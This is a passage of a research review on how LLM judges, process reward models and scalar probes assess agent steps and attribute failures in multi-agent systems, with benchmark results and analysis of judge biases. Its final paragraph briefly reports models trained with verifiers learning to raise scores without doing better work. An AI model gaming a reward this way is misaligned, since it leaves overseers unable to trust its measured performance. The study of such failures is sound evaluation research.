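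Judges also call too many steps correct. Fan and colleagues analysed the mistakes of two models, one Gemini and one Qwen, and found this bias in both, though it was worse in Qwen. Based on the benchmark's label proportions, a judge that marked every step +1 would score roughly 63%, and eight of the 11 Qwen and Llama models scored lower than that. Leniency is a serious fault in a judge meant to flag errors, but it does less harm when the judge only has to rank candidates.

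The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often labelled +1. Whether a search was useful may depend on how the agent later uses the results. But only about 5% of the steps are neutral, so they can't account for much of the best judge's 18% error rate.

Reinforcement learning on 800 of the labelled trajectories raised a model's step accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. Some of that gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as the carry-forward rule. Each task has five trajectories, so some test tasks may also have appeared in the training data.

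All 20 verifiers in the main comparison were general-purpose language models following written instructions. Fan and colleagues didn't test any existing process reward model (PRM), so their results show how accurate judges are but not how judges compare with PRMs.

### Which agent, and which step?

Most of the labelled data for multi-agent runs is about failure attribution, which means naming the agent and step that made a run fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the task and a dataset, Who&When, with 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm built all but one of these systems, each for a particular question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The other system is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents whose logs have up to 130 steps.

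The verifier has to find the decisive error. Write Z(τ) = 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0,

where τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ is the run as it would have gone with that mistake corrected. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. The three annotators had to work out the corrected run in their heads. They spent about 84 hours on the logs between them and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels.

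Zhang, Yin and colleagues tried three ways of prompting a judge. In the first, it reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads the log step by step and stops at the first step it considers a mistake. The third is a binary search, in which the judge decides which half of the log contains the error and repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains, which takes six decisions for a 64-step log.

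The table shows GPT-4o's scores in 2025 when it also had the correct answer to the question. Most were lower without the answer.

| Method | Agent, short logs (%) | Step, short logs (%) | Agent, long logs (%) | Step, long logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

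The judge named the responsible agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, presumably because it could compare all the agents' behaviour. In short logs, however, this method was worse than guessing at identifying the decisive step. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

Many of the misses were fairly close. On the long logs, the judge that read the whole log at once chose a step within five of the labelled one 43% of the time. A combined method, which first picked an agent based on the whole log and then checked that agent's steps one by one, found 12.3% of the decisive steps. It used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

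### Current judges

Newer models do much better but still miss most of the decisive steps in long logs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on part of Who&When in October 2026.

| Judge | Agent, short logs (%) | Step, short logs (%) | Agent, long logs (%) | Step, long logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
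| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 50.8 | 57.1 | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1 | 52.4 | 67.9 | 35.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1 | 42.9 | 67.9 | 28.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9 | 46.0 | 78.6 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the best result on long logs is 11 out of 28. With so few logs, the ranking of the five models is weak evidence of which is better. Other studies report lower figures. In *ReCast* (2026), another GPT-5.6 model, Luna, found the decisive step in about 32% of the short logs and 19% of the long ones when it read them step by step.

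Shortening the log first helps judges locate errors. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) filters out unlikely steps before the judge sees them, which raised the step accuracy of one judge-based method by 8.1 points to 50.0%. The method's agent accuracy was 72.3%.

The logs are part of the problem, because Who&When records what the agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in at least 21% of Who&When cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause of the failure from the log alone. The paper's own benchmark, TraceElephant, covers 220 failures by three systems, one of which is a single software-engineering agent with separate planning and tool-use modules. Its records include each agent's prompts and incoming messages, and the system's configuration.

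A judge that could look things up in these records, much as a programmer would, named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. When it had only the agents' outputs, those figures were 54% and 17%. Letting it rerun the system from a suspect step raised step accuracy to 33.3%.

TraceElephant also reversed one of the earlier findings. Judges that read the whole record at once found 28.1% of the decisive steps, compared with 16.7% for those that went step by step. Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts became too long for the model to handle. The best way to prompt a judge therefore depends on the logs, and going step by step doesn't always make the task easier.

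Early errors are especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the judge found 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the run but only 8% of those in the first third. A bad plan may look reasonable until something built on it fails. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that makes a search query too narrow, so that a later agent looks at fault when it reports "no results found".

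### People disagree about the answer too

For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts separately read 289 logs and marked every step that they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, a given colleague had also marked it only about 48% of the time.

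Experts can disagree about where a run went wrong even when they label carefully. One may think that the agent should have searched the web first, while another is happy for it to start by writing code.

A study by In, Kim and colleagues therefore scores judges on how they rank steps. Each model reads a log three times and ranks the steps by how often it names them. A ranking scores higher the closer it comes to putting the steps with the most expert votes first, and a perfect ranking scores 1. On short logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for a random ranking. On long logs, it scored 0.44, compared with 0.13. Combining one reading each from models made by different companies worked better than combining three readings by one model.

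They conclude that language models looked bad at attribution because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is partly right, because exact-match accuracy gives a judge no credit for picking a step that one expert in three would also pick, even though that choice isn't simply wrong. But a score of 0.44 leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the benchmarks can't be the whole problem.

The benchmarks also define the responsible agent differently. When the checker in the ticket problem approves candidate B, Who&When attributes the failure to the calculator, which made the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant attributes it to the checker, because its annotators look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the run can still recover while an agent whose job is to catch errors has yet to act. A judge that understands the run perfectly could therefore be marked wrong on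 one of the two benchmarks.

Some failures have no decisive step. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) used replay to search 596 failed runs by customer-service agents for an action that had put the goal out of reach. They found such an action in only 66 runs (11.1%). In the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded, and by convention the label goes to the point where it gave up.

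That point is usually at or near the end. On Naagarajan and Streif's data, a rule that ignores the content of the run and always picks the last step is right between 67% and 96% of the time. They propose subtracting the accuracy of the best rule of this kind from every reported score. On the runs where the agent gave up, none of the methods they tested beat the rule, although several published systems clearly beat it on other data.

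### Models trained to find the fault

Training usually improves attribution scores. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) start with a prompted judge's guess. Three more copies of the same model, each prompted with different instructions, review the guess and vote, with votes weighted by stated confidence. The judge trains on the guesses, reviews and votes, then works without the reviewers.

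On short Who&When logs, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's accuracy from 31.0% to 69.0% in identifying the agent at fault and from 19.0% to 38.1% in identifying the step. GPT-4o improved from 52.4% to 61.9% on agents and from 11.9% to 31.0% on steps. The trained Qwen judge beat AgenTracer, an earlier model built for attribution, which scored 45.2% on agents and 11.9% on steps. The test set seems to have only 42 logs, so the Qwen judge's gain on steps is eight more correct answers. The training didn't remove the tendency to blame agents that check or look things up late in a run, where other agents' mistakes first become visible.

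A scalar score can also locate errors. Zheng, Wu and colleagues trained a linear probe that scores each step with a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations at the end of that step, then picks the step with the highest score. Using activations from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe found 47.6% of the decisive steps in short logs and 28.6% in long ones. The best prompting method found 14.3% and 7.1% with the same model.

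Zheng, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model encodes information about the error that doesn't appear in its written answer. But the probe was trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark and the prompted model wasn't, so training may explain part of the difference. The result still shows that a scorer that generates no text can match much larger judges on short logs. *StepFinder* (2026) similarly reports that a small trained scorer beats prompted judges on Who&When at a much lower cost. Oh and colleagues showed that reward models without such training do very poorly at the task.

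High scores from trained models warrant caution. Labelling real failures is slow, so several newer datasets deliberately insert errors into runs, which means the location of each error is known in advance. Who&When Pro has 12,326 trajectories made this way, according to *CatchBench* (2026). *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these trajectories still have more than one acceptable answer.

Inserted errors can leave traces unrelated to the mistake. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked at 311 Who&When Pro runs by an agent that plays text games. A simple classifier that saw only the wording of one step at a time picked the faulty step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which read each run in full, picked it in 58.8%.

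In these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stops right after the inserted error. Small judges trained on the labels learned to rely on this and scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9.

A second dataset, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with errors that agents made on their own. The verifier sees the run one turn at a time and has to flag the error at the turn where it occurs. This is closer to checking intermediate steps than reading a finished log is.

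| Verifier | 108 inserted errors (%) | 55 natural errors (%) | All 163 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, current turn's words only | 65.7 | 20.0 | 50.3 |
| Trained probe, all turns so far | 77.8 | 30.9 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 48.1 | 54.5 | 50.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, prompted | 63.9 | 54.5 | 60.7 |

The probe has the highest overall score only because two-thirds of the errors are inserted. On natural errors, both prompted judges beat it by more than 23 points. Inserted and natural errors differ in subject, however, since all the coding failures are inserted and most of the natural errors come from agent tasks. Within agent tasks, the probe's drop from inserted to natural errors shrinks to 8.5 points and could be chance. It is therefore unclear whether the artificial errors or the change of subject hurt the trained models, but the prompted judges were less affected.

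### Why a poor fault-finder can still choose well

A judge that names the decisive step in a failed log with only 30% accuracy may still be useful for steering a system. Steering requires the judge to choose which of three candidates to continue from, and the same judge can perform very differently on the two tasks.

Imagine a judge that notices half of all faulty steps and wrongly objects to one sound step in ten. It reads a failed run, step by step, in which the first error comes at step 6. To name that step, it has to accept five sound steps and then notice the faulty one. The chance of this is

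0.9⁵ × 0.5 ≈ 0.30

If the first error comes at step 16, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 10%.

Now the same judge chooses among three candidates, each of which has a 30% chance of being faulty. It picks at random from those it passes, or from all three if it passes none. A candidate is sound and passes with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and is faulty and passes with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. About 80% of the judge's choices are therefore sound, compared with 70% without the judge. This reduces the share of faulty steps by about a third, even though the judge would get most attributions wrong.

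Choosing is also more forgiving in other ways. A later agent may repair a bad choice, and the judge doesn't have to decide which of several mistakes mattered most, a question on which the experts disagreed. Attribution benchmarks also contain only failed runs, so their errors are ones that the agents, including any checkers, did not correct. These are probably harder to spot than the average error.

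Attributing an error is in one respect easier than choosing a continuation, because the judge knows that the run failed and can see what each step led to. A judge choosing a continuation has to predict what each option would lead to, so good attribution doesn't guarantee good choices.

Fan and colleagues' experiment on GAIA gives some evidence that judges that label steps more accurately are not always better at choosing among finished attempts. Several judges each picked one of eight finished attempts at a question. They first kept the attempts they expected to be correct, then used their own step labels to choose among those. DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking chose best, at 64.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash without thinking at 58.5%, although Gemini had labelled 73.8% of GAIA steps correctly and DeepSeek only 60.2%. A majority vote scored 49.1%, and a perfect choice would have scored 77.4%.

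The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so DeepSeek's lead over Gemini is three questions. DeepSeek scored 56.6% using only its predictions of success. Adding its step labels produced four more correct answers, even though about 40% of its labels on GAIA steps were wrong. Its score dropped to 50.9% when it judged each step independently instead of using the carry-forward rule.

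## What makes verifiers misjudge a partial trajectory?

A verifier can misjudge a step because it receives too little or too much of the run, or because it tends to favour certain kinds of output. In the main multi-agent comparison, every verifier received the full history of the run, which may not have been the best choice, at least for the judge.

### How much history to show

Venkataramani and colleagues also tried three other inputs for the GPT-5-mini judge, always at agent level. In the first, the judge saw the question and the candidates for the current step but no history. In the second, a model summarised the history and the current step together. In the third, the model summarised only the history and left the current step in full.

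Debate's published results, including the standard deviations, are identical with and without the history, so they probably come from the same runs. The averages in the table therefore cover only the other five systems.

| What the judge saw | AIME24 (%) | AIME25 (%) | GAIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 64.7 | 54.7 | 16.3 |
| Current step only | 73.8 | 64.6 | 20.5 |
| Full history and current step | 72.7 | 58.0 | 21.0 |
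| Summary of history and step | 72.6 | 61.9 | 18.3 |
| Summary of history, step in full | 73.6 | 62.7 | – |

Showing the verifier only the current step worked better than showing it the full history in 11 of 15 comparisons, including nine of the ten on the mathematics exams. Only two of the 15 differences pass the rough test used earlier for a clear result, and both favour the current step alone. Leaving out the history evidently did little harm and may have helped.

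One likely reason is that all three agent-level candidates share the same history, so that history often can't help the judge tell them apart. In the ticket problem, candidate B's last line, 35 − 21 = 15, is wrong whatever came before it. The history matters more when a candidate relies on something that appears only there, such as a search result.

By the study's own calculation, the full history also took an average of 269% more tokens than the current step alone. The average is slightly lower, about 237%, when calculated from the token counts published in the same study, and ranges from 91% more in DyLAN to 380% more in AFlow. The two sets of figures differ more for summaries. The study puts the summary of everything at 25% more tokens than the current step, but by its token counts, this summary is 78% shorter than the step in MaAS and 79% longer in ADAS. Producing a summary also requires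 an extra call to a model, which has to read the history first.

Venkataramani and colleagues conclude that summaries work best for systems with long histories, namely MaAS and DyLAN. This holds for MaAS on the exams, where summarising the history but keeping the current step in full beat using the full history by 4.2 and 7.0 points. But DyLAN did at least as well with the current step alone. In MAS-Zero, summarising everything lowered the AIME25 score from 42.2% to 32.2%, which is worse than having no judge.

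On GAIA, summaries did worse than the full history in five of the six systems. Venkataramani and colleagues suggest that the summaries lose details needed to check tool use and search results. For instance, a summary might keep a candidate's answer but drop the line from a web page that supports it.

The judge might therefore have had a larger lead in mathematics if it had read less of the history. But the reward models also read the full history, and if long, mixed inputs hurt them more than the judge, using the full history inflated the judge's lead.

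### Could long histories explain the PRM's losses?

The process reward model (PRM) might have lost because it couldn't read the whole run. If it could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, it would often have missed part of the history in MaAS, where the average history is more than twice that long. In the other four systems with published counts, the average is 2,300 tokens or less.

History length alone can't explain the PRM's losses. In MAS-Zero, where the average history is only about 1,400 tokens, the PRM never beat having no verifier and lowered the score by an average of 5.4 points. In MaAS, it beat having no verifier in all six settings, by an average of 4.4 points. A better explanation may be that runs in MAS-Zero have over four times as many steps as runs in MaAS, so a poor verifier makes more bad choices. Length could still matter in particular runs, because a full history keeps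 growing and some histories are much longer than average.

### The same run in a different form

Agent systems often hide part of what happened. One action may stand for several smaller ones, or an agent may report a result without showing the work behind it. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) measured how often a judge's correct verdict stays correct when steps are combined or left out in these ways.

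Seven language models each judged about 2,200 cases from four benchmarks of agents' work, first in their original form and then with some of the evidence hidden. Evidence was hidden by merging several actions into one, by showing only the task given to another agent and the result it returned, or by cutting earlier history while keeping the most recent steps. The run itself and the correct verdict stayed the same.

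Of the verdicts that were correct at first, 31.0% became wrong or went missing when actions were merged, 30.9% when delegated work was hidden and 20.3% when earlier history was cut. Hidden delegated work is the most relevant case for multi-agent systems, where a verifier may see an agent's report but not the steps that produced it.

These averages include judges that examine the evidence more formally and can decline to give a verdict. When actions were merged, a judge that read the run and answered gave wrong verdicts in 15.8% of the cases it had previously got right, and almost never declined. A judge that listed its evidence and then audited its own reasoning gave wrong verdicts in 9.4% of such cases and no verdict in another 39.9%. The judge in *MAS-ProVe* had to rank three candidates, so it was closer to the first of these judges.

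Some of the lost verdicts were probably already unstable. In a smaller test with two of the models, asking them again with the same reduced evidence recovered 22.5% to 33.1% of the lost verdicts. Restoring only the names of the hidden actions and tools recovered 34.0% to 53.9%, and restoring everything recovered 73.6% to 82.5%. The measure also leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to right, so overall accuracy may have fallen by much less than 31%.

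Hiding evidence did much more damage here than removing the entire history did in the multi-agent systems, but the two studies hid different things. Without the history, the judge in *MAS-ProVe* still received each candidate in full. Merging actions or hiding delegated work can remove the evidence that a verdict depends on. Cutting earlier history did the least damage in both studies. For someone building a system, showing the verifier how an agent did its latest piece of work is probably more important than showing it everything that came before.

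### Judges that approve flawed work

Judges also make mistakes when they can see everything they need. They tend to approve too much, as in Fan and colleagues' step labels. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) calls this agreement bias and measures it on about 1,300 tasks that agents attempted on websites and desktop programs.

In one kind of task, an agent must buy the cheapest product of a certain type. It searches for the product, clicks the first result and adds it to the basket without comparing prices. Judges tend to accept such runs and write reasons to support the verdict.

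Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy called Self-Grounded Verification. The judge first sees only the task and the starting screen, and describes what a good run would involve. It then assesses the run against this description. Because the judge writes the description before seeing what the agent did, the agent's choices can't influence it. The table shows how often several judges accepted successful runs and caught failed ones, with and without the description step.

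| Judge | Successes accepted (%) | Failures caught (%) | Successes accepted, two steps (%) | Failures caught, two steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96 | 34 | 90 | 51 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96 | 40 | 92 | 65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90 | 64 | 87 | 78 |
| GPT-5 nano | 84 | 65 | 82 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 78 | 85 | 87 |

Stronger judges caught more failures, but even GPT-5 missed more than a fifth of them without the extra step. Taking a majority verdict over several attempts barely helped. On the web tasks, it raised one judge's share of failures caught from 47% to 48%. Majority voting won't improve a judge much if it is wrong about failed runs at least half the time.

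The extra step made judges slightly stricter with successful runs too, but the benefit for steering outweighed this. On the web tasks, an agent succeeded 45% of the time alone, 46% with feedback from an ordinary judge, and 54% with feedback from the two-step judge. The ordinary judge brought token use to 1.5 times the agent's own, and the two-step judge to 2.2 times.

Agreement bias probably did less harm in *MAS-ProVe*, where the judge only had to rank candidates, unless it hid a real difference between them. If the judge does not penalize the false subtraction in candidate B, it may rate A and B as equally good and choose between them almost at random. Such choices would have reduced the judge's lead over the reward models.

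### When the judge and the agents share a model

GPT-5-mini served as both the agents and the judge in the main comparison. Venkataramani and colleagues mention self-preference as a risk, citing a 2024 paper by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng that found that language models recognise their own text and favour it.

A strong model's answers are often better than those of other models, so its preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To separate bias from justified preference, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. Each of 11 models compared its own answers with those of seven others.

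In mathematics, when exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, its own was correct 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer in 86% of cases. Models that solved more problems were generally better judges (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), but they were also more likely to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced this tendency.

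A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem is likely to repeat it while checking, and would then accept the same wrong answer from any source. The 86% may therefore have little to do with the judge recognising its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) raises this possibility and tests it with comparisons that don't include the judge's own answer.

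Some judges seem to favour related models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which simulated customer complaints, all four judges favoured their own families, though GPT-5 did so the least.

None of this could have inflated the judge's results in *MAS-ProVe* by much. All three candidates came from GPT-5-mini, so the judge couldn't favor its own model's work over another's. *MAS-ProVe* also determined whether a run succeeded by comparing its final answer with a known one, not by asking the judge. Shared mistakes are a more serious concern, since GPT-5-mini may overlook the errors it tends to make, which would have reduced the judge's lead. FARE-20B's slightly better results as a judge fit this, but its training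 for evaluation could also explain them.

Judges may also struggle with problems they can't solve. Venkataramani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Krumdick and colleagues, which found that judges become much less accurate when a task exceeds their ability. This could explain why the judge helped less on AIME25, the exam that is harder for GPT-5-mini.

The context experiment suggests that the judge's limited ability can't fully explain its small gain on AIME25. With the full history, the judge, GPT-5-mini, raised the five systems' scores by 8.0 points on AIME24 and 3.3 on AIME25. With only the current step, the gains were 9.1 and 9.9, even though GPT-5-mini was no better at solving AIME25 problems. The scores vary a lot between runs, however, so some of the change may be chance.

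### Order effects

A judge's verdict can depend on which candidate comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge. The effect could be smaller when one candidate contains an obvious error.

Order doesn't always matter this much. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), judges ranked five responses at a time. They ranked a response first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, depending on its position, which is close to the 20% expected without any order effect. Order effects also vary among ranking methods. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found them strongest when judges had to produce the ranked list directly, and weaker when judges went through an intermediate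 step.

Scoring against a rubric doesn't remove the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), rearranging the rubric changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases, even with the judge that had the least overall bias.

The code printed in *MAS-ProVe* sends the candidates to the verifier once, in the order the system sampled them. All three come from the same agent with the same instructions, so their order is unrelated to their quality, and choosing by position is effectively random. If the judge chose this way 30% of the time, it would lose roughly 30% of its benefit. The code also picks the first candidate if it receives no ranking, which is effectively random too. The reward models scored each candidate separately, so order effects would have reduced the judge's lead over them.

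### Standards that change over time

Scoring drift is a change in a judge's standards over time, which can happen when a developer updates the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) describes a system whose judge selected the top 30% of proposals. Replacing the judge, Mistral-Small 3.1, with version 3.2 changed 59% of the selection, and the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score.

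A judge's verdicts can also drift when the user changes nothing. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge changed some of its labels when it relabelled 150 answers a day later. A Claude judge repeated its main yes-or-no decision on 95.3% of the same answers. *QuantiBias* then used Claude as its primary judge and fixed the version of Gemini. Vendors can change which model a name refers to, so *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) checked for drift by having every judge score the same 12 essays at three points during data collection.

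Drift in a judge's scoring matters less when the judge ranks all the candidates in one call, because the drift affects them all. It is a bigger problem for a system that accepts every step above a fixed score, and for anyone who wants to repeat the multi-agent comparison with a newer version of GPT-5-mini. A downloaded reward model has an advantage because its weights stay the same.

### Reward models that approve flawed work

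Scalar models can be even more lenient than judges. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the PRM from *MAS-ProVe*, on PRMBench, another set of labelled reasoning steps. The PRM accepted 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 82.9% of the correct steps and 41.8% of the wrong ones. ThinkPRM, a generative model, accepted 49.1% of the wrong ones.

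Agrawal and colleagues propose that PRMs are lenient because their training data contains too few wrong steps. In PRM800K, only 14.2% of solutions are entirely correct, but 73.1% of steps are correct, because a failed solution usually contains many sound steps. A model trained to label each step separately can therefore do fairly well by approving whatever looks fluent and plausible. The Qwen PRM was trained on different labels, so this explains its leniency only if those labels were similarly unbalanced.

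Accepting wrong steps limits what a verifier can achieve by choosing among candidates. Suppose it gives only a yes or a no and accepts every correct candidate. If p is the share of candidates that are correct and α is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, then even with an unlimited number of candidates, the chance of choosing a correct one can't exceed

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

If 70% of candidates are correct (p = 0.7), a verifier that accepts 69% of the wrong ones can reach at most 77% accuracy. If it accepts only 42% of them, the limit rises to 85%. A verifier that rejects some correct candidates but never accepts a wrong one has no such limit, though it may need many candidates. With only three candidates, as in *MAS-ProVe*, both kinds of mistake reduce accuracy.

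The limit is less strict for a real PRM, which can accept a wrong step but still rank it below a correct one. This is presumably how the Qwen PRM guided Zhou and colleagues' beam search so well. Leniency probably contributed to the PRM's poor results with multi-agent systems, but we can't infer how much from the rate on PRMBench.

To reduce the leniency, Agrawal and colleagues trained the PRM to compare steps that follow the same history. They paired correct steps with wrong ones, and also with later steps from the same solution, which may be true but come too early. In the ticket problem, such a step would be subtracting $21 from $35 before working out how many tickets the group bought. After this training, the PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps, down from 69.3%, but rejected 12.7% of correct steps, up from 4.3%. Adding more examples but still training on each step separately lowered the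 share of wrong steps accepted only to 67.0%, so the comparisons seem to account for most of the drop to 47.1%.

Outcome reward models can have a different problem with unfinished work. In two case studies on mathematics solutions, *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) found that an outcome model's scores fluctuated from step to step and had little to do with whether the steps were correct. A model trained to rank steps sometimes kept giving high scores after a fatal error. These case studies illustrate the advantages of another method, so they can't be used to estimate how common such errors are. If the Skywork model in *MAS-ProVe* behaved the same way, this would help explain why it performed worse than the judge.

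### When the verdict is a training reward

A wrong verdict during a search affects one run, but one used as a reward for training the agents can affect every later run, because training makes the overrated kind of step more common. Agrawal and colleagues use the formula behind progress advantage, with the verifier's score as the reward, and point out that the trained model is very sensitive to overrated steps. For example, with a drift penalty of β = 0.25, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored step by e², or about 7.4.

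Agrawal and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one with the original PRM and one with their improved version. The copy trained with the improved PRM scored 42.5% on GSM8K, and the other scored 31.2%. On the other five tests, the copy trained with the improved PRM did better on two and slightly worse on two, and neither copy solved any problems on the fifth, AIME.

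Judges don't necessarily provide better rewards. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried rewarding individual reasoning steps using a judge's verdicts, fixed rules and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these rewards gave a useful training signal on either dataset, at any of three model sizes. The rewards that looked plausible were specific to one kind of task, so those that suited linear algebra didn't work for logic.

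A model trained with either kind of verifier may learn to get high scores without doing better work. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) reports this happening with a PRM. Known answers and program tests are safer rewards where they exist. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, feedback becomes more prone to miscalibration and correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.
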